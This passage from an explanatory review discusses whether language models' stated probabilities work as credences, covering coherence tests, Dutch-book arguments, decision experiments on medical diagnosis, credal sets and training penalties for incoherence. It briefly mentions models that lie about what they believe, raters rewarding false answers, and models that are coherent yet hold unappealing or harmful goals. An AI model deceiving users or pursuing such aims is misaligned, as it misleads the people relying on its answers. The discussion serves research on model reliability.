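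Further training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire the function of representing the world accurately, and de Finetti's theorem about accuracy then applies to the model as it does to a person. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, however, that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, even when those answers are false.

They also define a model's credence in a proposition p. They add up the probabilities of all the ways the model might agree when asked "Is it the case that p?", then divide by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. A model that has probability 0.6 of agreeing, 0.2 of disagreeing and 0.2 of replying in some other way has credence 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. By design, the definition doesn't guarantee that credences in p and not-p sum to 1. It fails for a model that can lie, which may answer "yes" to something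 it doesn't believe.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) rejects definitions of this form. A reply such as "probably" also expresses an attitude to p, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change the result. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies because they regard the hedge as a comment on the model's own confidence.

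Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the other ways of measuring credences. A single stated probability is a random draw, and the spread of repeated answers depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer "yes" about 69% of the time at 0.5 and 55% of the time at 2. They suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, but note that nobody has explained why the spread of answers would then match the model's credence.

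Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. On this approach, coherence helps determine whether a model has beliefs at all, so a very incoherent state would be a poor candidate for a belief rather than an irrational belief. Goldstein makes a similar point about behaviour. Psychologists can explain people's mistakes as biases or noise that interfere with their beliefs and desires, but he thinks the probabilities of words explain a model's mistakes better than any beliefs would. That isn't decisive, since both neurons and beliefs explain what people do.

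Even if coherence norms apply to language models, a model may give incoherent answers because it is good at another task, predicting text. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a body of text in which one author always asserts a claim and an equally prolific author always denies it. If the first wrote 60% of the formal text and 40% of the informal text, a perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked formally and 0.4 when asked informally. If the model traded at those prices, a bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, sell it back for 60 cents and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not remove the gap, because style is evidence about who is writing. A model that is supposed to answer questions shouldn't let a user's style affect its answers like this, because the user's choice of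 style is not evidence about the claim.

### Testing stated probabilities against decisions

Researchers can test whether a model's stated probabilities work like beliefs without settling whether they are beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the model would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

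They assumed that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, but they allowed any utilities, some random variation in choices and a consistent distortion of probabilities, such as treating small ones as larger. If the stated probability is such an agent's real credence, it reflects everything the agent knows about whether the patient is ill. Learning the true diagnosis should then not help an observer who already knows the stated probability to predict the agent's decision. If it does help, the agent used information that the stated probability left out. A higher stated probability should also never make the agent less inclined to diagnose the condition rather than rule it out.

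| Model | Tasks (of 4) in which the true diagnosis helped predict decisions, given the stated probability and the patient's details | Tasks (of 4) with a significant reversal between any two actions | Typical change in stated probability when told that squared error would be the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3 | 2 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 3 | 0.09 |
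| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 3 | 0.22 |

Without the patient's details, a statistical test found a link between diagnosis and decision in all 16 combinations of model and task. Many of the links were weak. Knowing the diagnosis improved predictions of the decision by less than 1% in some combinations and by 23% in the worst case, DeepSeek on fever. Most of the reversals involved deferring. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are often useful for predicting what a model will do, but that users need to check this for each model and task.

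They also tested coherence by comparing a model's direct answer with the average of its answers given different possible further facts about the patient. Models that did better on the decision tests were not consistently more coherent. A model's probabilities can therefore be coherent without guiding its decisions, and vice versa.

A model with stable credences could still fail the main test. Stated probabilities varied by about 0.1 between repetitions, and a noisy report of a stable credence would leave out information that affects decisions. An agent with a credal set could fail too, because its decisions might depend on the lower end of a range, which can't be recovered from a single number. Passing doesn't prove much either, since an agent that chose its actions and its stated probabilities at random would pass.

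### Applying the theories

The argument from accuracy applies most easily to language models, because it requires only that a model's probabilities are meant to be accurate. The Dutch book argument also requires a single agent to hold all the probabilities, and Savage's theorem requires a complete set of preferences, which a model may not have.

Staffel's approach fits with measuring how far a model is from coherence, but a small measured distance can be misleading. Dragonevskiy found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was almost perfectly coherent within each question format, partly because nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. But a bettor could make a guaranteed profit averaging 0.064 per unit staked by exploiting differences between the model's probabilities in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format.

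Logical induction provides no standard for a particular forecast, because its guarantees concern a reasoner that keeps learning forever, and a model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Its idea of limiting the bettor is still useful, because checking a large set of logically connected claims for full coherence can take an infeasible amount of computation. Dragonevskiy therefore considers bettors who can combine only a few claims at a time.

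The view that rationality doesn't require coherence requires the fewest assumptions about a language model. Inconsistent forecasts from a model reveal an error whether or not the model has beliefs, just as conflicting readings from two thermometers in the same place do.

### When a spread of answers is a credal set

Suppose a model gives the chance of rain as 40%, 50% and 60% when a user words the question in three different ways. On Mahtani's account, an imprecise credence consists of all the numbers an agent might have named, so these answers could represent an imprecise credence. But a user can widen the spread by raising the model's sampling temperature, which doesn't change its evidence about rain.

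The model's answers about rain can be compared with its answers to a question that the evidence settles, such as the chance of heads for a coin known to be fair. If the answers vary as much for the coin as for rain, the spread is probably noise. The spread more plausibly reflects an imprecise credence if it is narrow for the coin, wide when the evidence is thin, and narrower when the user supplies specific evidence. If the credence is imprecise, the model should also sometimes decline both sides of a bet on rain, and when it is undecided between two options, slightly raising the prize for one should often leave it undecided.

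Dragonevskiy restates Walley's result that a set of probability ranges avoids a sure loss exactly when at least one coherent distribution fits inside all of them. Any sufficiently wide ranges pass that test, including ones due to noise, so passing it isn't enough to show that the ranges of a model's answers reflect a credal set. A user can get better evidence by asking for a full set of related probabilities in each conversation. If every set is coherent and the sets differ, together they at least have the form of a credal set.

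Even then, the differences may not reflect a reasonable response to evidence. Betting against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, someone could make a median sure profit of 0.43 on questions about mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, out of a possible 0.5 for two conflicting answers. For capital cities the median was 0. The model's answers therefore conflicted where it probably knew less, which is where one would expect imprecision. But it was nearly certain of contradictory answers, whereas a suitably imprecise agent would be certain of neither.

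### Acting on a model's numbers

A person who uses a model's forecasts has their own credences and makes their own decision, so they can treat the model's numbers as evidence. Suppose a grower will lose $1,000 of fruit if there is a frost, and can prevent the loss by covering the trees for $300. Covering them is worthwhile if the probability of frost is above 0.3. In separate conversations, a model gives a probability of 0.45 for frost and 0.65 for no frost. The second answer implies a probability of 0.35 for frost. Both answers favor covering the trees, so the grower doesn't need to resolve the inconsistency.

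If covering the trees costs $405, the first answer favours covering them and the second doesn't. The repairs also lead to different choices, since taking equal amounts off both answers gives frost a probability of 0.40 and rescaling them gives about 0.409. The grower should look for the mistake by, for instance, reading the model's reasons or checking another forecast. Repair is justified if the numbers are supposed to express one forecast, nothing indicates which is wrong and the grower has to decide, but not if the grower knows which answer is wrong or the numbers are the limits of a real range. If the probability of frost really runs from 0.35 to 0.45, leaving the trees uncovered has an expected cost of $350 to $450, and a grower who follows maximin will pay $405 to cover them.

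Separate conversations are better for finding errors, while a single one is better for getting a set of numbers to calculate with, although the model may make its later answers consistent with a bad first one. The user can also ask in another conversation what the model would do, because tests by Yamin and colleagues suggest that its decision sometimes reflects information missing from its stated probability.

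Dragonevskiy replaced a small Qwen model's probabilities with nearby coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs consisting of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs consisting of two phrasings of the same claim.

### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes penalizing incoherence during training. Developers would generate sets of related questions, collect the model's answers and set the penalty to the largest sure profit a bettor could make from them. They wouldn't need to know the correct answers, only how the questions are logically related. If the largest sure profit is zero, no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. The penalty also covers contradictory answers to different wordings of the same question.

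The method also applies to choices. If a model buys basket X when it could have afforded Y, then buys Y when X would have cost less, the two purchases cannot both fit a utility function that always favours having more. Another test checks whether a model's investments fit a single combination of credences and utilities.

A developer has to decide which axioms to enforce, and in doing so takes a side in the dispute over precision. Requiring subjective expected utility would penalize a model for preferring bets with known chances in Ellsberg's urn, and Andrews notes that some people might want that preference in a system facing real uncertainty. Researchers have developed tests for weaker axioms that permit maximin expected utility.

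Dragonevskiy tried a penalty of this kind on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training taught the model to answer factual questions and penalized clashes between its answers to a claim and its negation, or between its answers in two question formats. In two of four runs, the model became coherent but less accurate, in some cases by giving everything a probability near 0.5. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims known to be true or false and ran the training ten times.

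| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure profit from a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Sure profit from two question formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The Brier penalty alone reduced the first kind of profit to 0.118 but did not reduce the second, so the penalty on incoherence produced the improvement across formats. The training was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where factual accuracy fell to about 51% in one of four runs.

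These failures illustrate Andrews's warning that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. A model that satisfies every axiom acts on some set of credences and utilities, but "both could be terrible". It could be certain of falsehoods and pursue harmful aims without accepting a Dutch book. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. He therefore treats the penalties as a supplement to other tests and training methods, which must determine whether a model's beliefs are accurate and its aims acceptable.
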